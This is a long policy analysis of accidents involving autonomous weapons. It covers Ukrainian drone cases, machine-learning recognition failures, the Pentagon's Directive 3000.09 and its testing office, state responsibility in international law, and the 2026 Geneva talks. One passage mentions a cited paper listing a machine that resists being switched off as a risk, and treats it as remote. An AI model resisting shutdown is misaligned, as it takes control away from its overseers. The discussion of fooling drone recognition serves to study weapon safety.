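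The evidence for this is thinner than for Zaporizhzhia. It depends mainly on what one man in the drone business said at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, two years after the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. Nobody watched the attacks, so the inspectors had to infer what the ten drones had done from what they found on the ground, on a stretch of front where other weapons were also killing people. Even if one drone hit each soldier and one hit the truck, seven are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, failed to explode, struck the same targets again or hit something the inspectors did not notice.

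The senders' intention in Zaporizhzhia is unknown. According to Kokhanovskyy, the senders near Bakhmut specified an area and wanted the drones to destroy what was in it, with no particular person in mind. A death there could be unintended only if a drone struck outside the area, struck after the test period, or hit the wrong type of target.

The limits on time and place are fairly firm. A quadcopter's battery limits how long it can search, much as a timer limits a mine. The limit on place depends on the drone knowing its position, which jamming can prevent, as it may have done with the drone in Estonia. The limit on target type is the weakest. If Kokhanovskyy's words describe the orders exactly, there was no such limit, and everybody in the area was an intended target. He was probably speaking loosely, and the commander may have meant enemy soldiers and their vehicles, relying on location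 to identify them. That works better close to a front line that civilians have left than it would in a city.

### The medic and the soldier who surrenders

Suppose a drone killed a Russian medic who was bandaging a wounded man in the area. The law of war protects medics, but whether her death was an accident depends on how somebody worded the target type. If the type was "everything", she was within the limits, and the drone did what its users intended. If it was "enemy fighters", she was outside them, and her death was an accident at least under UNIDIR's looser wording. The stricter wording also requires a failure. The drone might have correctly recognised her as a person, which was all its designers had trained it to do. In that case, the failure would lie in using a person detector to find fighters.

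It is also hard for a drone to identify her as a medic. If its camera image is 1,280 pixels wide and shows a strip of ground 100 metres across, each pixel covers about 8 centimetres. A medic's armband would be one or two pixels wide.

A soldier who is a legitimate target when a drone takes off stops being one if he drops his rifle and raises his hands. Like a mine after a ceasefire, the drone can still attack even though the situation has changed. A pilot watching the video could see the raised hands and turn the drone away. Near Bakhmut there was no video, so the people who sent the drones could not have learnt of a surrender or responded to it. The software could have spared a surrendering soldier only if someone had trained it beforehand to recognise surrender and programmed it not to attack.

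Tests might miss the problem. Suppose that forty people are in the area, of whom 36 are fighters, two are medics and two are trying to surrender. A program that recognises people perfectly would attack all forty. An engineer who checked only whether each target was a person would find no errors, but one who checked whether soldiers could lawfully attack each target would find an error rate of one in ten. Israeli officers reported the same rate for Lavender, but in this invented example the errors have nothing to do with the quality of the software.

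The definition of an accident also gives commanders an incentive to issue vague orders. If a commander orders an attack on one man, hitting another man by mistake is an accident. If he orders an attack on everything in a field, nobody there counts as a wrong target, so his drones will have fewer recorded accidents even if they kill more people he would have spared if asked. The only remedy is to write down before the launch who is not a target, so that an investigator has a standard for judging the result.

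### How recognition fails when nothing is broken

Developers train a program to recognise propane tanks by showing it thousands of labelled pictures, not by giving it a written description. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels. In use, it scores how closely an object on camera resembles the patterns it has learnt and treats the object as a target if the score is high enough, so it can be wrong even when every part works properly.

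By the time of UNIDIR's paper, engineers called this an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defined accidents in machine learning as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real systems. The paper is about AI in general, with examples such as cleaning robots. Under its definition, no part has to break, and the harm comes from the design, where Leveson would also look for it. But the definition still depends on what somebody, usually the designer, intended, so it would not settle the Zaporizhzhia case.

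Their list of problems included distributional shift, in which a system meets conditions unlike those in its training. Ordinary testing can miss this. Colijn and Podar (2025) explain in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that developers commonly split their pictures at random, train the program on one part and test it on the rest. Both parts then come from the same places and seasons. Suppose 90 per cent of the pictures show summer and 10 per cent show snow, and the program is right 98 per cent of the time in summer and 60 per cent in snow. Its test score is about 94 per cent. An army that first uses the program in snow will find it right only 60 per cent of the time, even though nobody changed the program and the test was honest.

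War itself also changes conditions. Colijn and Podar give the example of armies changing their uniforms, which makes a program trained on the old ones steadily less accurate. They offer arguments and invented scenarios rather than tests, and some of the risks they list, such as a machine that resists being switched off, seem remote from a cheap drone that looks for fuel tanks, although nobody can send a switch-off command to a drone without an antenna. Their argument about changing conditions is much stronger because it depends only on the machine continuing to apply what it learnt.

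A program can also rely on a cue that often appears with the target, as the computer in UNIDIR's story relied on the weather to recognise tanks. If most of the training pictures of propane tanks show a white cylinder beside parked cars, a program might learn "white cylinder beside cars", and it would then attack a water tank in a school car park. The training pictures cannot reveal the mistake, because the cue and the target always appear together in them. Pictures from a simulator may add other misleading cues. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the Times that the Russian system had trained in virtual reality.

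People in Zaporizhzhia are already trying to exploit these weaknesses by putting up plastic sheets at unusual angles around propane tanks, Rzeczpospolita reports, so that the shapes no longer match what the drones have learnt. This may protect the tanks, but it is unclear what a drone does when it finds no match. If it attacks the next closest match, the sheets could cause it to hit somebody else's building.

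There is little evidence on how often any of this happens in combat. The crash on 6 July may not be an example, since the drone could have recognised the tanks correctly and then steered badly. The figures that armies and companies publish are mostly about hits. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. According to the ministry, a person still makes the decision to attack in those strikes. Hindustan Times describes ministry tests in which a drone had to lock on to a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot's help. A test with one vehicle measures whether the drone can hit it, but testers would have to add an ambulance to learn whether the drone would avoid attacking one.

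Ukraine has also tested drones that choose their own targets, using them against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that no civilians had died. The risk is hard to judge from this without knowing the number of flights, and if the drones send back no video, nobody may be able to tell whether he is right.

Supporters of these weapons argue that a well-trained drone can be more precise than a shell because it can keep assessing the scene until just before it strikes. This is an advantage over artillery only if the software is trained to recognise reasons not to attack as well as targets. If the Russian drone's software looked only for objects such as propane tanks, a clear view of Bubynets trying to run away would have made no difference.

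## The Pentagon's directive: failures that could lead to unintended engagements

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) counts a weapon as autonomous if people choose only a type of target and leave the weapon to find one. A drone that searches a city for propane tanks, as the one in Zaporizhzhia may have done, would normally need special permission under the directive. UNIDIR took its definition of failure from this policy, which the department first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023.

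The directive aims to minimise "the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements, which are attacks on someone or something that the commander or operator did not mean to target. It does not define "accident". UNIDIR treats an accident as a kind of failure, whereas in the directive an unintended engagement is a possible result of a failure.

### Unintended engagements and accidents

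| | Accident (UNIDIR) | Unintended engagement (2023 directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Persons | Somebody must come to harm | Force against the wrong person is enough, even if it misses |
| Objects | Damage to objects alone does not count | Force against the wrong object counts |
| Time and place | Part of the definition | Absent from the definition, but covered by separate design rules |
| Collateral damage | Not mentioned | Counts only above what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow |
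| Is a failure required? | Yes in one wording, not clearly in the other | No |

Firing a missile that narrowly misses an airliner, or attacking an empty ambulance, is therefore an unintended engagement but not an accident. The Patriot failure at Dhahran was not an unintended engagement, because the battery did not fire.

In 2012 the Pentagon defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" unintended persons or objects. In 2023 it changed this to force "against" them, so the definition no longer requires damage. Human Rights Watch, which reviewed the new text with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, thinks the change may have narrowed the definition. If a weapon hits its intended target and the damage spreads to civilian infrastructure, the force was not used "against" the infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term.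 Both could be right, because the new wording adds attacks on unintended targets that miss, but may leave out indirect damage. The definition still includes excessive collateral damage, which covers some of the cases that worry Human Rights Watch.

A mistaken belief about the target is harder to classify. The planners of the Minab strike seem to have hit the building they aimed at, wrongly believing that it still belonged to a naval base. The definition, read literally, excludes the strike because they intended to target that building. It covers the strike only if "intend" refers to a kind of target rather than a particular building. UNIDIR's limits must be read the same way for the downing of flight 655 to count as an accident.

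### Limits on time, area and target

Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what commanders and operators intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, a commentary on the new text, Scharre (2023) concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

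The limit on area is harder to keep than the limit on time, because jamming can prevent a weapon from determining its position but can't stop its clock. Under the directive, a drone that loses track of its position should request operator input, or stop if jamming has also cut the radio link. This rule doesn't protect against spoofing, because the drone has no indication that it has left the area. The directive also requires weapons to work against enemies who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testers should include spoofing.

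The directive gives weaker protection to the limit on who or what the weapon attacks. Before development starts, senior officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use account for "risks to non-targets". Scharre considers this 2023 addition important, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack the wrong thing. But the directive has no matching instruction to stop when the weapon may have the wrong target. Such a rule would be harder to implement, because a weapon can use a clock to detect that time has run out but has nothing to alert it when its software classifies a tractor as a tank with high confidence.

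The directive sets no maximum for time or area either. A weapon that searches a whole province for a month complies if its commander intended those limits. UNIDIR's definition has the same weakness, because fewer events count as accidents when an order is vague.

### What "acceptable levels" means

In 2023 the department added a sentence to its definition of failure. Minimising failure now means reducing the likelihood and effects of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job, not "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

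To minimise something usually means to make it as small as possible, so by using the word the department accepts that its weapons will sometimes attack the wrong people or objects, and that a mission can justify some of this risk. It could hardly field such weapons otherwise. A Patriot battery, for example, can protect people only if it is able to fire, and any weapon able to fire might hit the wrong target.

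The difficulty is in deciding how much risk is acceptable. Suppose a base faces 20 missiles in a war, and its defensive weapon has three settings:

| Setting | Wrong attacks | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 20 |
| Cautious | 1 | 5 |
| Permissive | 10 | 1 |

Moving from off to the cautious setting stops 15 missiles and causes one wrong attack. The permissive setting stops only four more missiles than the cautious one and causes nine more wrong attacks. A commander could reasonably accept the first change and refuse the second, especially if a wrong attack might hit an aircraft with people on board. The directive would allow either setting if the responsible officials judged the result acceptable.

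The directive contains no figures. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", which Scharre expects will help settle how safe a weapon must be before approval. A threshold would constrain officials if they had to set it before the tests; otherwise they could choose one to fit the results.

The new sentence also explains "minimising failure" only in terms of unintended engagements. A drone that crashes in an empty field has failed without attacking anything, so such crashes could double without breaching this duty. This is a weakness because harmless failures are the most plentiful evidence of how reliable a weapon is. Other parts of the directive partly compensate by requiring the services to collect data on weapons already in use.

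### What the directive leaves out

The directive does not cover mines, although they can kill long after their users' purpose has ended. It also excludes unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, cyber weapons and unarmed platforms. The drone boats in the 2025 tests were almost certainly unarmed, so the directive would not cover them. The people who review armed boats will learn from those tests only if somebody passes the lessons on. Planning software such as Maven is probably excluded too, because the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons.

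The directive covers homing missiles like the Harpoon but classes them as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow procedures that maximize the chance that only the chosen target is in front of the seeker when it switches on. The Navy's procedures failed to ensure this off Hawaii in 1988, and a Harpoon hit the merchant ship *Jagvivek*.

The directive requires three top officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this senior review. The department also exempts some operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, but that equipment can have people inside. Scharre counts aircraft as materiel, so a Patriot in automatic mode could apparently qualify for the exemption, although Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft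 in 2003.

The 2023 version widened this exemption to cover supervised weapons that are on a network but not in the same place as the people they protect. Previously the weapon had to be in the same place, so somebody could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Human Rights Watch accepts that an exemption for this kind of defence may be legitimate, and the exempt weapons must still be tested.

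### Testing, and the office that checks it

A poor test usually causes no immediate harm, but it leaves a flaw in the weapon that may cause harm years later. Testing is therefore a good example of the processes that UNIDIR places under inadvertent risk.

The armed services run most of the tests themselves. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 as an independent check. Under the directive, the director oversees the standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans for major programmes and others under the office's oversight. The director then evaluates whether the tests give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon's developers have minimised the probability and consequences of failure. Once a weapon is in service, the director sets standards for collecting data and can order new tests after a change to the system.

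Those later tests cover what the department calls operating states. A state is the system's status at a given moment, such as automatic mode with the launchers on standby, and a "state transition matrix" shows how the system can move from one state to another. In two of the incidents described earlier, someone changed the system's state by mistake. An order to make launchers ready led to the loss of the F/A-18 in 2003, and a mistaken message unlocked the autonomy mode of the drone boat that capsized its towboat in 2025.

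Checking every such move is a lot of work. A weapon with four on-off settings has 16 states and 240 possible moves between them, and adding a fifth setting raises those numbers to 32 and 992. Most of these moves may be harmless or impossible, but testers have to establish which ones.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive. His memo cited an internal review that had found redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth put the savings at more than $300 million a year. Most of the savings must have come from contracts rather than salaries, since they equal over $6 million for each of the 48 posts cut.

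Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut to DOT&E reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee critical programmes properly. The critics' main concern is independence, because a service that has spent years and billions of dollars on a weapon has reasons to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably. DOT&E exists to review the result without that stake in the outcome.

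Hegseth's argument has some merit. Slow approval can also lead to deaths if troops go without a defence they need, and a second office that merely repeats the services' work adds little. But the directive still requires the services to test their weapons and the director to evaluate the results, now with about half the staff. It would be difficult to prove that the cut had led to any particular accident, because nothing about a flaw shows whether a departed evaluator would have caught it.

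### Arguments over the 2023 text

Human Rights Watch objects that the department weakened its testing requirement. In 2012, testing had to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough to minimise failures, while in 2023 it only has to provide "sufficient confidence". Scharre agrees that this requirement is softer. It is also more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee that a weapon will never fail. But "sufficient confidence" means little without a maximum error rate and a required level of confidence that the weapon stays below it, and the directive specifies neither.

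The group also criticises the waiver, which lets the deputy secretary of defense set aside the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request a waiver together, but Scharre points out that since 2023 any one of the authorised officials apparently can. Outsiders know little about how often the department uses the review or the waiver. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through the review, and in 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The review may have discouraged developers from proposing weapons that would need it, or it may have had almost no effect.

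A third objection is that the department removed the word "control" from several passages. It kept the requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not explain what level is appropriate. The official said "control" had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it includes the physical act as well as the mental decision. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, the officer who ordered the launchers to ready exercised judgment without having control.

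Human Rights Watch would also ban some weapons, including autonomous weapons that target people. The directive bans none, so the two approaches differ most over the "acceptable levels" clause. Human Rights Watch argues that never engaging targets might be the right policy for some weapons.

Scharre makes the best case for the new text. He led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he is not a neutral judge, but he points out where the department relaxed its rules. He considers one addition particularly important, the requirement that an approved weapon be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or the enemy's expected countermeasures change substantially. The services must also watch for changes in a weapon or its surroundings that call for more testing, even if the weapon is exempt from senior review.

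These rules address a cause of past failures. Before Dhahran, someone required to check what had changed since the Patriot was designed might have noticed how long the batteries were running. But the rules still depend on someone recognising that a change matters, and Army officials failed to do this even after seeing the Israeli data.

### What changed in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, suggested that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war.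 According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order came during a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons.

The department does not seem to have published a new version as of early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or issued one privately, but the 2023 text is still the latest version that outsiders can check.

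Other policies have changed around the directive. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, a separate document that it has not released. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, but this describes present practice and the chapter is about the future.

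In September Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of weapons that shoot down drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists its main changes. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need. If tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will give interim approval while others complete the paperwork. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth had issued a corrected version by 10 November, so some of these details may have changed.

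The memo does not amend the directive, but it affects how officials will judge what is acceptable. Commanders have to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This is sensible in principle, since a base without a defence against drones is in danger every day. But an approaching drone is more obvious than a flaw nobody has tested for, so officials under pressure will probably give too much weight to delay. The ban on repeated reviews is also risky. A weapon that passed its review for a remote desert base may encounter air ambulances and light aircraft if it is moved near a town, and the ban is safe only if officials treat such a move as a material change.

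Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. His planners aim to have it partly working by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). They are also developing a way of buying weapons that stresses rapid testing and fielding (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). A Senate committee's bill would create a similar command with its own authority to conduct operational tests. That command would have the same conflict of interest as the services, which already test weapons they want to buy. Because its purpose would be to field autonomous weapons quickly, independent evaluation would become more important, but Hegseth has halved the staff of the office responsible for that evaluation.

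## The Geneva talks: what international law does with accidents and the risks behind them

The Pentagon's directive binds only American forces, but the law of armed conflict binds every country's forces and, as Anews points out, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. That law has no separate category for accidents. When a weapon kills the wrong people, whether somebody broke a rule depends largely on what the attackers knew and what they did beforehand.

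### Mistakes, precautions and legal reviews

The basic rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from combatants and aim only at combatants and military objects. A soldier who honestly mistakes a farmer for a fighter does not normally commit the war crime of attacking civilians, because that crime requires intent. The best-known precedent on honest error concerns the German general Lothar Rendulic, who devastated northern Norway in 1944 because he expected Soviet troops to pursue him. He was wrong, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948 because, given the information he had, he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary.

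Many states add that the mistake must be reasonable. This is a weak safeguard if an army teaches its crews to trust a computer, as the US Army taught its Patriot crews before 2003, because a reasonable crew member will then trust it. To the extent that the training excuses the crew member, it is also the cause of the mistake, and a criminal court is unlikely to try anybody for the training.

An attacker who honestly mistakes a civilian target for a military one can still breach the duty of precaution. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States, Israel and Turkey are not parties to the protocol,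 but most of these duties are also customary law, which binds all states. A planner who relies on an old database entry without rechecking it may have broken the duty to verify, even if he believed the entry.

Attackers can fulfil the duty to call off an attack only if they can still stop it. The users of a drone without an antenna, like the one that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, cannot recall it, so they can take precautions only before launch. They would need to be much surer of what is in the area than a pilot who can watch and turn away.

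Article 36 of the same protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves and rarely publish the results. The reviews concern whether a weapon is lawful, and a weapon is not unlawful just because it goes wrong once in a thousand uses. UNIDIR thought it unclear, "at best", whether such reviews would develop into a framework of technical standards.

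Several fatal accidents fall largely outside the law of armed conflict. The nine soldiers at Lohatla died in a peacetime exercise. The law also gives troops little protection from their own side, so it barely covers the three airmen whom Patriot missiles killed in 2003.

### When a state answers for harm it did not intend

*Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) sets out the test for state responsibility from articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. A state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is usually easy, because whatever an army does counts as the state's own act. In 1906, French officers at firing practice aboard a warship killed an American on a passing American ship. The officers had not meant to hurt anyone, but they had been careless,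 and France paid reparation. The missile that hit the freighter *Jagvivek* off Hawaii in 1988 raised a similar question about responsibility for unintended harm.

Breach is harder to establish. Albader holds that a state is always responsible for malfunctions of its own weapons, but this arguably depends on how one reads the rule against attacking civilians. If the duty is not to direct attacks at civilians, a state whose well-tested weapon swerves into a crowd may not have breached it, since nobody directed the weapon there. If the duty is to ensure that civilians do not become the target, the state has breached it however careful it was. Victims of an accident may therefore have a legal claim only on the second reading.

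Even after a breach, a state can plead force majeure if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligation. The plea fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation or if the state had assumed the risk.

Lawyers disagree about whether the defence is available in war. Treaties of 1907 and 1977 make a state responsible for "all acts" of its armed forces, which some read as absolute. But an arbitral tribunal accepted the defence when an enemy destroyed French lighthouses that Greece had requisitioned in 1915, and the Commission recognised that bombs released by accident from an aircraft in distress might qualify.

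Albader argues that the plea should always fail for autonomous weapons. Malfunctions and hacking are well-known dangers, so neither is unforeseen. A malfunction is also not beyond the state's control, because the state chose to deploy the weapon. If an enemy hijacks the weapon, compliance may become impossible, but the state assumed that risk by fielding it. Albader compares this with the treaty on space objects, under which a state that launches a satellite is absolutely liable for any damage the satellite does on the ground.

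The conclusion is attractive because otherwise a state might reduce its responsibility by giving its weapons more autonomy, but the argument for it is weaker. Albader's example of a foreseeable malfunction is apparently the Lohatla gun, described as semi-autonomous, although the crews were aiming by hand and the inquiry blamed a broken mechanical part. And if merely using a weapon means assuming the risk that it fails, the same must be true of every aircraft that carries bombs, which would eliminate the exception for an aircraft in distress. Under the Commission's commentary, a state assumes a risk only if it does so unequivocally. States did so in the space treaty by agreeing to liability in writing, and a similar clause for autonomous weapons would settle the matter.

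The defence might arise in a case like the stray drone in Estonia. If Ukraine launched the drone and Russian jamming diverted it, Ukraine would have to argue that the jamming was irresistible, because by 2025 it could not be called unforeseen. Estonia could reply that Ukraine knew the danger when it launched.

### UNIDIR's complaint

All these rules on responsibility take effect after the harm. The prospect of a trial or a claim may make an army more careful, but it does not show which part is about to break. In 2016 UNIDIR complained that the Geneva talks also focused on responsibility and that such forums "do not seem to have grappled with" accidents, though it acknowledged that a few experts had alluded to unintended risks at that April's session.

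UNIDIR also warned that operators could become "designated scapegoats" for machines they could not reasonably understand or control. Punishing them would satisfy the demand that somebody be held responsible but would not make the next accident less likely. The institute asked who would be held accountable for the earlier decision to field accident-prone weapons, and how.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

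The talks have since moved some way towards UNIDIR's concern. A group of government experts met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine transcript of a preparatory meeting. The report's text was still not public two days later, when The Express Tribune published *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

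The report sets out "elements" of a possible instrument without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said the elements include risk-mitigation measures for various stages of a weapon's life. These measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, described an earlier, more detailed draft from July in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft prohibited the use of a weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. It called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for "adequately predictable and reliable" functions for identifying, selecting and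 engaging targets. It also required traceability and explainability, which would help an investigator find out why a weapon had attacked the wrong target.

A few delegations brought last-minute changes to the text. Austria complained that important paragraphs had been removed, and Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on human control. France listed missing subjects that needed more work, including the technical characteristics of tests, the legal review of modified weapons, and limits on a system's freedom to change its own mission parameters. These omissions matter for accidents because calling a weapon "predictable" means little without an agreed way to test it, and a review of the original weapon does not cover later software.

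In den Bosch's summary gives no maximum number of hours or square kilometres for a weapon's search. The July rule on effects covers duration and area indirectly, because it is harder to anticipate what a weapon will find when it searches for longer or over a wider area. The ICRC has called since 2021 for explicit limits on duration, area and scale. Turkey put on record that it reads one paragraph on human control as allowing autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, the person authorising the mission chooses the limits, much as under the Pentagon's directive.

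The definition of these weapons also affects which accidents an instrument would cover. On the group's last day, according to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose. It apparently leaves out a weapon sent against a "specific group of targets" that the attackers picked themselves, such as a particular formation. It does cover a weapon if the attackers choose only a category of target and the system finds the targets that belong to it.

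A drone that searches a city for propane tanks is therefore covered. A Harpoon fired at one known hulk probably isn't, although it can home in on the wrong ship. A Patriot seems to be covered even when an operator approves each shot, because it can fire without approval.

### The November mandate

The 128 parties to the convention held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. They gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The talks ended at nearly 4:45 on Saturday morning. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* reports that diplomats spent hours overnight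 on a handful of words, and that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

Russia had told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States praised the agreed text on control and human judgement, and asked for more work on how existing law applies and on when states should review modified weapons. In November the United States was among the states that opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, according to Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*.

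Midway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a treaty (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In October, 163 states had backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, but an instrument need not be binding. Austria, which wants a treaty, had warned that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not resolve the open questions.

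During the conference the ICRC urged states, in *Autonomous weapons* (2026), to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Afterwards it regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a binding instrument that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricts the rest. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible.

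The choice of verb probably matters less than the convention's practice of deciding by consensus. Even under a mandate to negotiate, Russia or the United States could have blocked the final text. Supporters of a treaty could leave Geneva and write one among themselves, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, but a treaty without the main military powers would bind few of the armies closest to using these weapons. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere.

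### What each measure would act on

The measures under discussion can address failures, the limits within which users intend to cause harm, or the assumptions and processes that make accidents more likely.

| Measure | Where it stood by late 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Testing in realistic and variable conditions | In the July draft; France wants technical detail | Failures |
| Predictable and reliable targeting functions | In the July draft | Failures |
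| No use unless users can anticipate and limit the effects | In the July draft | Limits on target, place and time |
| Attacks only on objects that are military by nature | In the December 2025 draft, gone by July; the ICRC wants it back | Limits on target |
| No weapons that target people | ICRC proposal | Limits on target |
| Limits on a system changing its own mission parameters | Absent from the agreed text, according to France | All the limits |
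| Legal review of modified weapons | Left for later work | Assumptions and processes |
| Voluntary exchanges between states on how they apply the law | US proposal | Assumptions and processes |

The restriction to objects that are military "by nature" would address errors that arise when an object's use changes. A tank or a warship is always military, whereas a bus is a military target only while an army is using it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a time and returned to civilian use before the strike. A weapon with the bus still on its target list would match it correctly to its data and kill the passengers. The restriction would also keep autonomous weapons from attacking petrol stations. It would not prevent misidentification. Ballistic missiles are military by nature, but in 2003 a Patriot fired at a supposed ballistic missile hit an American jet.

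The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, partly because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at significant risk. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, criminals and armed groups. The ban would not protect a driver whose vehicle a weapon mistakes for a military one. But it would end the use of recognition software to determine which people may be attacked, the task it is worst at, since a person's status can change with a gesture.

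The two measures on assumptions and processes are the least developed. The United States proposes exchanges about legal practice, but the warning that could have saved lives at Dhahran was technical data about a drifting radar. Exchanges about failures and near misses would probably prevent more accidents, but armies have good reason not to tell their rivals how their own weapons fail.

### Prohibition or technical standards?

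UNIDIR put forward two options in 2016. The first was a precautionary ban, or a moratorium until states agreed how to prevent accidents and how to verify that each country met the standard. Under this option, anyone who wanted to introduce an autonomous weapon would have to show that it was safe. The second option was a set of technical standards, with procedures for testing and verification, guidance on assessing risk, training for users, and fail-safe measures.

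Under the precautionary option, a weapon stays out of service if nobody knows how often it attacks the wrong target, so no commander gains by leaving the question unexamined. But regulators would have to define "demonstrate its safety" as a maximum rate of wrong attacks. Proving a rate of no more than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 faultless trials. If regulators required the same proof separately for summer, snow, towns and open country, testers would need 12,000 trials, and a major software change could mean starting again. Regulators would therefore have to choose between a strict threshold that amounts to a permanent ban and a lax one that offers little protection.

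A broad ban would also remove defences that save lives. If it defined autonomous weapons by their capabilities, it would apparently cover the Patriot and perhaps the automatic guns on warships, and few states would give those up. UNIDIR thought the prospects for a ban "dim". Even a narrower ban may not last. Five European states that feel threatened by Russia have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which are far simpler than autonomous weapons.

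The same convention offers a precedent for technical standards, since its protocol on mines limits how many scattered mines may still work after a set time. Similar limits could cover how often a weapon may attack the wrong target, or how far a drone may fly after losing its position. But a manufacturer can test thousands of mine timers in conditions much like those in the field, while an error rate for recognition software holds only in conditions like those of the test, and an enemy will try to create different ones.

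Verification is the other obstacle. Turkey declared in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Inspectors who can't see a weapon's software could instead watch it being tested against a mix of targets and decoys. This would catch some failures, but it would also show a potential enemy what fools the weapon. UNIDIR noted that, for the same reason, a commander may not want weapons to be too predictable.

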